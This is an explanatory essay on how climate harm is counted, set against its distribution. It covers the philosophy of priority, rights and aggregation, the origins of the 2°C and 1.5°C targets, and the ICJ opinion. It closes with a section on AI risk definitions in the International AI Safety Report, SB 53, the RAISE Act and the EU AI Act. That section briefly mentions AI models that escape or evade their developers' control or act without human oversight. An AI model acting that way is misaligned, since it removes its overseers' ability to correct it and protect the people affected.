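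Suppose a fund can pay for only one of two projects. One would raise the incomes of a million islanders from $500 to $510 a year. The other would give drought-resistant seeds to 500 million farmers and raise their incomes from $600 to $700. Under the strict rule, the fund must help the islanders, although the farmers are almost as poor and would gain 5,000 times as much in total. Even if each dollar counted twice as much for the islanders, the farmers' gain would be 2,500 times as large, so a believer in Parfit's kind of priority would buy the seeds.

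A government that relied on the distributional reason could go wrong in the same way if it acted on the risk to one group without checking how its response affected others. Measures against climate change can hurt poor people. In an article for the news site SciDev.Net, the philosopher Simon Caney reports accusations that American bioethanol policy undermined the right to food and that palm-oil biodiesel in Malaysia drove people off their traditional lands.

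Knight proposes combining total welfare, the position of the worse off, and people's responsibility for their situation. He divides each group's gain or loss by its resulting income, then multiplies by a responsibility score, which he sets at 800 for the poorest quarter and 200 for the richest. The formula gives 2°C of warming a moral value of −2.72 and 5°C a value of −12.32.

He admits that the scores are illustrative, but 2°C would count as a loss even if all four groups had the same score, because the poorest quarter loses a much larger share of its income than anyone else gains.

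### Basic needs and human rights

A third approach sets a minimum that everyone is entitled to. Caney, in *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Moral Thresholds*, argues that climate change violates three human rights. These forbid people to arbitrarily take someone's life, create serious threats to their health, or deprive them of the means to feed themselves. He deliberately keeps the rights narrow, with no duty to provide healthcare or food, so that readers who doubt more generous rights could still accept the argument.

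In the SciDev.Net article, Caney argues that climate change is dangerous when it undermines people's ability to enjoy their rights to life, food, water and health. He thinks a 2°C limit is likely to be too high. His chapter cites an estimate that 50 million more people would be at risk of hunger by 2080 with 2.5°C of warming, and 70 million with 3°C. On his view, we can show that warming is dangerous without subtracting the people who would eat better.

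He also rejects discounting for these harms. Caney argues that the rights at risk don't become less important because their holders will live later.

Caney's approach supports the distributional reason because it protects each person separately. But it covers only severe deprivation. If warming made the world's middle classes 10% poorer without pushing any of them below the minimum, the total global loss would be enormous but might not count as a rights violation.

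Knight mainly objects that people's basic interests conflict. The political scientist Bjørn Lomborg has argued that warming will prevent more deaths from cold than it causes from heat. As Knight reports, Caney replies that it would be wrong to kill some people even if doing so saved others. Knight doubts that this reply works here, because cutting emissions is as much a deliberate policy as allowing warming. If both policies will lead to some deaths, a government needs a way to compare them.

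Caney argues that the rights don't have to conflict in practice. Rich societies could cut emissions by insulating buildings, flying less and giving up inefficient cars, while letting everyone heat their homes and grow food. Knight answers that governments already can't afford every treatment that would protect people's health, and expensive climate policies would leave them less to spend.

The disagreement also affects how costs should count. In his chapter, Caney compares emitters to slave owners, who couldn't defend slavery by saying that ending it would be expensive. But in a 2008 article that Knight quotes, Caney asks whether the cost of protection is reasonable before concluding that a right exists, and he judges that less than 3% of world output in 2030 is reasonable. The two positions are consistent if cost helps to decide whether a right exists but can't excuse violating that right.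 Caney would still have to explain at what point a cost becomes unreasonable.

Knight proposes a more limited right to be protected from dangerous climate change, except where that protection would violate someone else's equally or more important interests. This seems more workable, but it means rights no longer replace weighing one person's interests against another's.

### When small gains can't outweigh grave losses

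Some philosophers accept that numbers matter but deny that small gains to many people can add up to justify a disaster for a few. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker named Jones who is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they must free him, however many people are watching.

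In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm considers a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. She argues that the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Voorhoeve turned this idea into a procedure in 2014. The strength of each person's claim to help depends on how much they would gain and how badly off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The claims that count can then be added up.

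This procedure would rule out some of the trade-offs in a global total. If 400 million Europeans each saved €53 a year on heating by 2050, the total would be about €21 billion a year. An analyst who used FUND's rule of valuing each death at 200 times local income, with an income of $1,500 a person, would value Niger's projected 27,000 extra deaths a year at $8.1 billion. The heating savings would outweigh the deaths in a simple sum, but under limited aggregation they would not count against the deaths at all.

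The Europeans who would avoid dying of cold have a much stronger claim. Voorhoeve's procedure would let an analyst count their lives against lives lost to heat, so it can't justify ignoring every benefit of warming. A believer in limited aggregation would call warming dangerous when it causes grave losses that others could prevent by each making a modest sacrifice. If prevention destroyed other poor people's livelihoods, the number of people on each side would matter again.

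Critics argue that the view leads to contradictions. Enough lost legs might outweigh one death, a larger number of lost fingers might outweigh the legs, and so on down to sore throats. It seems to follow that enough sore throats outweigh a death after all. Voorhoeve can answer that a claim's relevance depends on what it competes with. Sore throats can count against a slightly worse illness but not against a death, so the chain doesn't show that any number of them outweighs a death.

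The answer is consistent but hard to apply to climate change, where many losses, such as a failed harvest or a forced move, are of intermediate severity. A 2% fall in a country's income could mean that everyone becomes slightly poorer or that a few people lose everything, so assessors would need separate figures for how severe each loss is and how many people suffer it.

### Judging risks before or after the outcome

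It also matters whether a person's claim depends on the risk they face beforehand or on the outcome. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

The second vaccine could be better for every child ex ante, meaning judged by each child's prospects beforehand, because a tiny risk of death may be preferable to a certain limp. But the first looks better ex post, when judged by the losses that result, because the second would lead to about 1,000 deaths and a death is much worse than a limp.

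Frick defends the ex ante view and would choose the second vaccine. If the doctors knew which 1,000 children would die, he would reject it, because nobody could tell those children that it was a good gamble for them. Supporters of the ex post view, such as Sophia Reibetanz, object that somebody is almost certain to die in either case, so it shouldn't matter so much whether anyone knows in advance who the victims will be.

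A related worry is that the ex ante view might permit dangerous medical experiments on people chosen by lottery, since each person's risk could be small and everyone might benefit from the research. Frick replies that a policy must be justifiable at every stage, and that once the lottery has picked a victim, the experimenters couldn't justify harming that person.

The moral assessment of climate change depends heavily on whether the same people face the risks and receive the benefits. The death rate in La Paz is projected to fall, so if all residents faced the same risks, each would be safer, even though heat would still kill some of them. An ex ante judge could call that an improvement for everyone in the city, while an ex post judge would still give weight to the complaints of those who died.

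People in Niger face a higher risk of death, and safer winters in Scandinavia don't reduce it. The ex ante view therefore doesn't remove the distributional objection when the likely victims live in known places. The objection is easier to answer on this view when nobody could have predicted who would lose.

Caney makes a similar criticism of cost-benefit analysis. Multiplying a harm by its probability gives an expected loss but doesn't show whether the people taking the risk are the ones who would suffer from it. A driver who speeds on an empty road is in a different moral position from a company that stores explosives near someone else's home, even if the expected loss is the same.

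### What compensation can and can't repair

If those who gain from warming fully compensated those who lose, much of the distributional objection would disappear. In Knight's table, the two richer groups gain $82.3 billion a year at 2°C, and the two poorer groups lose $29.7 billion. The richer groups could cover the whole loss and still be $52.6 billion better off. At 3.5°C, full compensation would no longer be possible, because the $48.4 billion in gains would not cover the $81.2 billion in losses.

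These payments would satisfy a utilitarian, and they could satisfy a prioritarian if the money reached the people who had lost and restored their wellbeing. A payment between governments might not do that. The possibility of payment isn't enough, and Kolstad and colleagues report severe objections to judging policies by whether compensation is possible.

Philosophers also disagree about who should pay. Kolstad and colleagues describe proposals to charge polluters, people who benefit from past emissions, or whole communities whose earlier members produced those emissions. Many past emitters are dead, and some had no reason to know they were doing harm. A different climate policy would also change how people live, whom they meet and which children they have, so many future victims would not have existed without the emissions. This makes it hard to say that the emissions left them worse off,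 which is known as the non-identity problem. Many philosophers think it can be overcome. Governments could also avoid much of the dispute by asking those most able to pay to contribute, without first proving that they did wrong.

Caney argues that violating a right is impermissible even if the victim is fully compensated. Breaking someone's arms is wrong even if the attacker pays them a million dollars afterwards. Victims are still owed compensation when prevention fails, but a government can't justify a planned violation by paying for it.

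Some losses also have no adequate replacement. A family that loses a harvest can buy food if compensation arrives in time. No payment can compensate someone who has died, and payments to relatives cover only the relatives' own losses. Money can buy islanders houses in another country, but it can't easily replace self-government on their own territory or a community that has scattered.

Cultural loss is a further problem because it may have no correct price. Kolstad and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to weigh the value of preserving a traditional culture against its members' income. If so, a community could become richer after moving and still have a complaint that no larger payment would settle.

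## Whose danger set the temperature limit?

Governments adopted 2°C of warming as their common limit in 2010. In Paris in 2015 they tightened it to "well below" 2°C and promised efforts to stay within 1.5°C. The 2°C limit originated in a remark about how far the climate had varied in the distant past. Governments added the 1.5°C goal because countries that feared for their survival demanded it. Neither figure was based on a total of the world's losses.

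### Where 2°C came from

In the 1970s William Nordhaus wrote that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) notes that the remark was tangential to his papers. He measured warming from the temperature of his own time, not from the pre-industrial average. Estimates at the time put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 2°C. According to the geographer Petra Tschakert (2015), Nordhaus used the figure as a rule of thumb in his early cost-benefit analyses and did not mean it as advice to governments.

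In 1990, researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed limiting warming to 2°C. They also warned that rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems might begin beyond 1°C, so they weren't presenting 2°C as safe. European Union environment ministers, including Angela Merkel, endorsed the limit in 1996. They did so to avoid severe impacts on human and ecological systems, according to the Hong Kong Observatory's *What is the "2°C Target"?*. That could refer to impacts on the world as a whole or on the people in most danger.

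*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) separates the arguments people have since given for 2°C. One is that it marks the boundary between safety and catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the Stockholm warning. Another, the only one that depends on a global total, is that it best balances the costs and benefits of climate policy. Jaeger and Jaeger also describe 2°C as a focal point, a number that countries can settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Countries that disagree about the right limit may still do better with a common one. Oppenheimer and Petsonk, reviewing proposed definitions of danger in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, found that specific examples implied limits anywhere from 1 to 4°C, which left countries plenty of room to disagree.

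The climate scientist Richard Betts compares 2°C to a speed limit. The danger at a given speed depends on many circumstances, but a separate limit for each would be unworkable, so the authorities set one that balances the interests of road users as a whole. The comparison works well for drivers, who share both the convenience and the danger. Someone who lives beside the road and owns no car has reason to want a lower limit, and small island states are in roughly that position. Luers and Sklar also object that a single target ignores how much values and perceptions of risk differ around the world.

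The 2°C limit met resistance before governments adopted it. American diplomats reportedly removed references to it from a draft statement for the G8 summit in 2008. At Copenhagen in 2009, world leaders recognised the case for a temperature limit but did not commit to the emission cuts it would need. The Cancún Agreements of 2010 made 2°C the official goal and provided for a review of whether it was strict enough, including whether to strengthen it to 1.5°C.

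### The case for 1.5°C

Small island states and the least developed countries had pressed for the lower figure, 1.5°C, which did not mark a known tipping point in the climate. According to *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World*, an article in *The Atlantic*, it entered the negotiations as a moral rebuke to the idea that the world could accept some suffering to burn fossil fuels a little longer.

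The islands' economies are so small that their losses would barely change a sum of world output, even with equity weights of the usual size. The islands' argument therefore depends on treating the loss of a country as something that gains elsewhere can't offset.

Physical estimates partly support the demand, but they don't single out 1.5°C. Experts who advised the UN review thought long-term sea-level rise might stay below 1 metre with 1.5°C of warming but exceed that with 2°C. Up to half of coral reefs might survive at the lower temperature. But without planned adaptation, a rise of less than a metre could flood most of Male, so the Maldives could face disaster even if the world kept to 1.5°C.

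Island states also have a stake in what counts as adaptation. When the IPCC experts described how "high" adaptation could reduce risk, participants in the review objected that forced relocation is hardly an option for small islands, because it would fundamentally change their livelihoods and culture. If assessors counted a successful evacuation as adaptation, they could report a low risk to islanders who had lost their country.

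The least developed countries' case was closer to the distributional reason for concern. Most of them would survive as states, but many of their people farm land that is already hot or dry. The experts projected larger losses of staple crops in some African countries than the world average, and thought farmers south of the Sahara would suffer significant harm even at 1.5°C.

A stricter limit would also be costly for these countries. Cutting emissions would cost Africa the most relative to its income, and the IPCC noted that some of the policies needed for 1.5°C might hinder efforts to reduce poverty. Concern for the poor therefore supports a lower limit only if richer countries pay enough of the cost.

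### The expert dialogue of 2013–2015

Governments carried out much of the Cancún review through a structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings from June 2013 to February 2015 at which national delegates questioned scientists. Its co-facilitators, Andreas Fischlin and Zou Ji, set out the results in the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). Fifty-three experts gave 60 presentations, and another 20 joined the discussions. Thirty came from the IPCC, and others from bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Bank and regional organisations in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Delegates asked roughly 260 questions. At the first session, the Alliance of Small Island States, the European Union and Switzerland presented their views on how to judge the 2°C goal.

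The experts used the IPCC's 2014 burning embers diagram to show what 2°C of warming would mean. Risk would be high for unique and threatened systems, extreme weather and the distribution of impacts, but only moderate for global aggregate impacts and large-scale singular events. A delegate could therefore regard 2°C as tolerable only by looking at the world total and ignoring the worst-affected groups.

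Some delegates asked why the IPCC rated the risk to unique and threatened systems as only moderate at the current level of warming, when it was already high in many places. The experts replied that combining risks masks regional differences, and that current warming can be unsafe for a village already facing severe impacts. The exchange exposed a weakness in all five reasons for concern, because assessors give each one a single colour-coded risk rating for the whole world, which turns even a category meant for exceptional places into a kind of average.

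The co-facilitators rejected 2°C as a "guardrail" within which everyone would be safe. They wrote that many people with little capacity to adapt, "notably the poor or otherwise disadvantaged", would still be at very high risk at that temperature. They proposed that governments treat 2°C as a defence line, an upper limit to defend stringently while aiming for less warming. Like the IPCC, they treated the question of which impacts are acceptable as a value judgment, and they added that global assessments should be considered alongside regional and local views.

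The evidence on 1.5°C was thinner because few studies had examined it, so the IPCC experts improvised a measure in which one unit meant a risk moving up one level. Going from 1.5 to 2°C raised each key risk by an average of half a unit. The average doesn't show whether a few risks became much worse or many became slightly worse, and a unit for coral reefs may not matter as much as a unit for food. In the UNFCCC report, the co-facilitators called the science on 1.5°C less robust but still advised governments to push the defence line as low as possible. When delegates asked how the extra cost of 1.5°C compared with the damage it would avoid, the IPCC answered that cost would not determine whether to pursue it.

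Tschakert, an IPCC lead author who wrote an inside account of the Lima session, went further than the co-facilitators. She called the 2°C target "utterly inadequate" for protecting those at most risk, as *Two degrees climate change target 'utterly inadequate', commentary says* (2015) reports.

Governments disagreed about what to do with these findings. At a meeting in Bonn in June 2015, some countries cautioned against picking and choosing from them, according to Chiew's *2013-2015 review*. *Remember the Science* (2015), by the campaign group Climate Action Network, blames Saudi Arabia and others for sidelining an agreement to send the conclusions to the negotiators drafting the Paris treaty.

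### What the Paris wording settled

The Paris Agreement sets the aim of "holding" warming to well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The first verb describes a result and the second an attempt. The treaty's stated reason is that this would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change, which supporters of either framing could accept. A separate paragraph on equity covers how countries carry out the agreement, and therefore how they share the work, but not how they chose the temperature.

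The 2014 risk levels roughly indicate which framing the Paris goal fits. If governments had considered only high aggregate risk dangerous, they could have accepted about 3.6°C of warming. High distributional risk began between 1.6 and 2.6°C, so keeping warming "well below" 2°C would stop it early in that range. For unique and threatened systems, the category that includes small island states, O'Neill and colleagues put the change to high risk at 1.1–1.6°C, and the 1.5°C goal falls near the top of that range.

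So the treaty text looks like a compromise between two levels of protection for the most exposed people, with total global harm playing little part. But this fit doesn't prove what motivated governments. A government that considered even moderate aggregate risk dangerous could have arrived at a limit of about 1.6°C without any special concern for islanders. And the treaty included 2°C because governments had already agreed on it, regardless of what the burning embers diagram showed.

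The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C lowered the threshold for aggregate impacts, but it came too late to explain why negotiators chose their limits. The IPCC wrote the report because governments asked for it in Paris.

The compromise left the treaty without a rule against passing 1.5°C temporarily, which matters most to the countries that had asked for that limit. Available scenarios for reaching the goal let warming exceed 1.5°C for a time, then brought it back down by removing carbon dioxide from the air. A temporary excess might make little difference to a century's total economic damage, but a coral reef that dies in the meantime may not grow back, and the sea would keep rising long after the temperature fell.

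### Why governments accepted a stricter goal

One explanation for the 1.5°C goal is bargaining. Small island states and their allies had kept it on the agenda since before Cancún, and because the climate conferences decide by consensus, a large group of poor countries could make it hard to reach a deal that left it out. The demand also came before most of the research on 1.5°C, which supports this explanation. But the same countries had failed to get the goal in Copenhagen and Cancún under the same rules, so bargaining better explains why 1.5°C was still an option in 2015 than why other governments then agreed to it.

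O'Neill and colleagues give science more credit. They write that the reasons for concern informed the expert dialogue, which contributed to the stronger goal in Paris. Several of them had worked on the framework, so they aren't neutral, but the wording of the Paris goal offers their account some support. Seven months before the Paris conference, the dialogue's co-facilitators had suggested a buffer zone "keeping warming well below 2 °C", nearly the phrase negotiators adopted. The dialogue gave governments a strong argument against calling 2°C safe, but much less reason to pick 1.5°C over, say, 1.7°C.

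A third possibility is that governments accepted the goal because it committed them to little. Each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions, and in 2015 a promise to pursue efforts seemed to oblige nobody to succeed. The experts had told delegates that the pledges countries made after Cancún were already more consistent with 3°C of warming than with 2°C. A government that was going to miss the old limit gave up little by agreeing to try for a harder one. This explanation fits the text well, but it can't explain why anyone would resist the goal, as Saudi Arabia reportedly did. At least some governments seem to have expected the goal to matter eventually.

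These explanations can all be partly right. The number could have come from bargaining, the dialogue could have discredited the claim that 2°C was safe, and the soft verb could have made the target easier for governments to accept. Testing this would require knowing which governments changed their position when the wording changed. Cointe and Guillemot (2023), in *A history of the 1.5°C target*, doubt that science and bargaining can be separated. They describe a "codependency" in which political goals shape what researchers study and the research gives the goals authority.

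### How 1.5°C became the primary goal

Governments have since strengthened the language of the goal more than their efforts to meet it. At Glasgow in 2021, they recognised that impacts would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C and resolved to pursue the lower figure. The 2022 conference in Egypt kept the target but did little to put the world on track to meet it, according to an article in The Conversation. In their first formal stocktake of progress, in 2023, governments accepted that they were collectively off track. To keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, they would have to cut emissions from the 2019 level by 43% by 2030 and by 60% by 2035. Prothom Alo's *Dreaming the impossible dream* quotes Cointe and Guillemot as writing that the target "appears increasingly unattainable".

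In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave these declarations legal weight. The UN General Assembly had asked it what international law requires states to do about climate change, after a campaign that began with 27 students. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* explains that all 15 judges joined the opinion, which does not bind governments but may influence later cases.

In its opinion, which the United Nations published as a General Assembly document, the Court calls 1.5°C the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". The judges accepted that the Paris text presents 1.5°C as an additional effort beside the 2°C limit. But under the law of treaties, later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning count in interpreting it, and the judges held that the decisions of 2021 and 2023 were such agreements. A sceptic could answer that the 2021 Glasgow decision, like the treaty, still refers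 only to pursuing efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C.

The Court also limited each government's freedom to write its own plan. A plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The standard is stricter for countries that have emitted more and can afford to do more. If later courts follow this reading, governments that accepted the goal in 2015 because it seemed to commit them to little will be obliged to do more than they expected.

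The judges based the status of 1.5°C on what governments had agreed and on the best available science. They did not base it on the islands' right to survive, although many participants in the case had told them that climate change threatened their states' existence. They also cited the IPCC's 2018 finding that 1.5°C is not considered safe for most nations, communities and ecosystems.

The Court recognised that small island states in particular have suffered, and are likely to keep suffering, greater harm because of their geography and level of development. But it did not give them a special legal status. A state that is "specially affected" or "particularly vulnerable" is in principle entitled to the same remedies as any other injured state. It would still have to establish which countries caused its losses and how much each owes, questions the judges left to future cases.

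## How do AI risk assessments count harm today?

The IPCC rates unequal harm and total harm separately, but people who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have no such pair of categories. Lawmakers in California and New York define catastrophe by the number of people hurt or the dollars lost in a single incident. Scientific assessments sort risks by cause or subject, and report effects on particular groups where researchers have measured them. European Union law requires some organisations to consider which groups an AI system could harm, but applies a different test to the most powerful models. A harm that is prominent in one document can therefore fall outside the definitions in another.

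### Two scientific assessments

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It covers general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as chatbots that can perform many tasks.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers people using AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons. Malfunctions include false information, faulty code and systems that escape human control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of capable AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss two of these, disruption of the labour market and threats to people's ability to make their own decisions.

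This grouping doesn't show how many people a risk threatens or who they are. A fake nude picture of one schoolgirl and a biological attack that killed millions would both come under malicious use.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, because scientific understanding is most limited there. It leaves broader social effects to other bodies, including a new United Nations panel. The narrower scope does not imply that bias matters less, but biased systems are among the clearest cases of unequal harm, so much of the evidence on how harm is distributed now has to come from elsewhere.

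Bengio and colleagues still give some evidence about groups. They report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the report's estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. AI could replace the person in an exposed job or make that person more productive, so the higher figure for rich countries could mean more harm, more benefit or both. Oxford CCAI's *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children* argues that the report leaves significant gaps in the evidence on children, even though it treats human autonomy as a central concern.

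The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members from every region. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, and a comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel sorts its findings into seven subjects, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its mandate excludes military uses, so the findings don't cover them.

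The panel has a short passage on "distributional harms", but evidence about particular groups appears throughout the report. The panel reports some effects by country, language, sex and age, but much less on income. It notes that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be better paid, but gives no figures comparing the effects on rich and poor households. It also doesn't rate risks on a common scale, so readers can't see how capable AI would have to become before each kind of harm turned serious, as the burning embers diagrams let them do for warming.

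Economic forecasts are the nearest thing to a global total. Over ten years, cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1%, while others project a 5–7% rise in output. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold, but real wages fall sharply. Workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines can do more than about 80% of tasks. Judged by output alone, the full-automation scenario would be the best of these forecasts. The panel calls distribution the "unresolved core question" about AI's economic effects.

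The two kinds of harm also differ in how well researchers can document them. Bengio and colleagues write that there is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media, whereas evidence on the risks of future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Under the IPCC's rule of detection and attribution, fake sexual images would already qualify as a moderate risk, but human extinction never could because no one would survive to detect it.

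### Deaths and dollars in state law

American lawmakers have been more specific about how much harm counts as catastrophic. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

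New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary from the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that New York and California define catastrophic risk the same way.

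The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets out the rest of the test. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
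- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are low for a definition of catastrophe. An attack that harmed 51 people in one village or congregation could qualify. The states measure the size of an event, not the harm to humanity as a whole, so a harm can meet the test even if every victim belongs to the same small group.

The cause of the harm and the way it spreads matter more. Suppose an AI translator gave wrong medical instructions to 60 patients in different towns, and all of them died. The total would exceed 50, but the deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents, and mistranslation isn't one of the listed causes. If a model helped someone poison 60 people at a wedding, those deaths would meet the test.

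The definition also doesn't add harm to people and damage to property together, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. Each person counts equally, whatever their income, but the dollar total is a simple sum that depends on how expensive the damaged property is. Reaching $1 billion would take the destruction of 1,000 houses worth $1 million each, or 200,000 houses worth $5,000 each. Lost wages would not obviously count, because the law refers to damage to property.

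Lawmakers chose the number of people in SB 53's harm threshold, and they lowered it while the bill was going through the legislature. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives a threshold of more than 100 people, while the Assembly's September 2025 analysis of the later text gives more than 50. The money threshold stayed at $1 billion. A disaster that killed 75 people would therefore have met the later threshold for people but not the earlier one.

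Developers have to report some much smaller harms. Under the RAISE Act, a critical safety incident occurs if a developer loses control of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) and even one person suffers bodily injury as a result. The developer must report this to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2028, a state office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents every year. The law doesn't require the office to report which groups the victims belonged to.

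Other state laws deal with some of the harms this definition leaves out. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state laws on AI concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. So the narrow definition of catastrophe doesn't mean legislators regard all lesser harms as acceptable.

AI companies have written their own definitions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Both state laws now require large developers to publish such a framework. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold for severe harm than state law does.

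| Definition | People killed or seriously injured | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

An incident that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California's definition but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's. The definitions serve different purposes. OpenAI used its own to decide which capabilities to track and guard against before any harm occurred. Still, the United Nations panel notes that developers set such thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

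### Two tests in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, approaches harm from both directions. Its fundamental rights impact assessment starts with the people affected. Before first using certain high-risk AI systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must list the categories of people each system is likely to affect and the specific harms each group might suffer. They must also describe their plans for human oversight and for responding if those harms occur. Companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance have the same duty.

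For example, a bank that used AI to score loan applicants might find that the system was likely to reject recent immigrants because they had short credit histories. The bank would have to record that risk even if only a few hundred of them ever applied. The requirement sets no minimum number of victims, and benefits to other customers don't offset the harm.

The assessment is a limited way to count harm. Each organisation assesses its own use of a system, so nobody has to add up the effects on the same immigrants across ten banks. Private employers that use AI to sort job applications generally don't have to do one. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so these assessments are not compulsory yet.

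The UN panel favours assessing an AI system's effects on human rights at every stage from design to use. The panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which researchers used to develop a practical method. It also favours assessing children's rights separately, because many frameworks for governing AI do not explicitly consider children.

The AI Act has a separate category, systemic risk, for the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk is one that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, though the Act sets no fixed number of deaths or dollars. Widespread discrimination could qualify, since fundamental rights are on the list, but a developer has to think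 first about scale, while the bank has to start with who might be harmed.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" differently from the EU's AI Act. They note that the Act uses the term for models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", while their report uses it for the results of widespread use. A model that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, but the report would class it under malicious use. The report counts the gradual loss of entry-level jobs as a systemic risk, but it is unclear whether that would meet the Act's definition.

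### Young workers in exposed jobs

Youth employment shows how a large change for one group can barely register in a national total. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, then compared employment among workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed jobs with that of older workers and workers in less exposed jobs. They also controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once, so if a software company cut staff because its sales had fallen, that alone would not count as an effect of AI.

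The UN panel describes the result as a relative decline in employment of roughly 15%. In an August 2026 update, the same economists put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers.

The 19% gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that AI has put 19% of young workers in exposed jobs out of work. Suppose a firm employed 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If the first number fell to 90 while the second rose to 106, young workers in exposed jobs would be about 15% behind, although only 10 of the original jobs had gone. The rest of the gap would be jobs they would have gained if they had kept pace.

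Total employment can look healthy even when AI reduces work for one group. Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2% of a country's workforce, a 15% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.3%, which ordinary hiring elsewhere could easily hide.

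Danish research cited by the UN panel, by contrast, found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The panel treats the difference between Denmark and the United States as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, since countries differ in how they train young people and how easily firms can dismiss them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the American figure covers only a narrow age group in the most exposed jobs. An average across a wider workforce could be close to zero even if that group had fallen behind. To test the panel's explanation, researchers would have to compare the same age group in the same occupations in both countries.

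The cause of the American decline is also uncertain. Many jobs exposed to AI involve working at a computer, so people can do them from home. Beginners often learn by sitting next to experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who need less training. Young people would then be hired less in the jobs that AI affects, even if AI had nothing to do with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this in 2025 by leaving out occupations that suit remote work, and the decline remained. Remote work is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the gap in the occupations they left out.

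Employers' accounts don't settle the question. The United Nations panel warns of "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, and finds it particularly acute in the current layoffs that companies attribute to AI. A company may find it easier to credit new technology than to admit it hired too many people.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap wouldn't show how much harm young people suffered. Some might take other jobs at similar pay, stay in education or stop looking for work, and none of them would necessarily appear in the unemployment figures. A graduate who takes six months longer to find a good job and one who never enters the profession are in very different positions, but both can contribute equally to a fall in employment at ages 22–25. To measure the harm, researchers would need to track the same people's incomes for several years.

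These workers are also not necessarily among the worst off. The panel cites research from Latin America showing that exposure to generative AI is concentrated among urban, educated people with formal jobs. Young American graduates may have been unlucky compared with slightly older colleagues, but they still have much better prospects than most people their age worldwide. The same was true of the European wheat growers in the IPCC's 2014 assessment.

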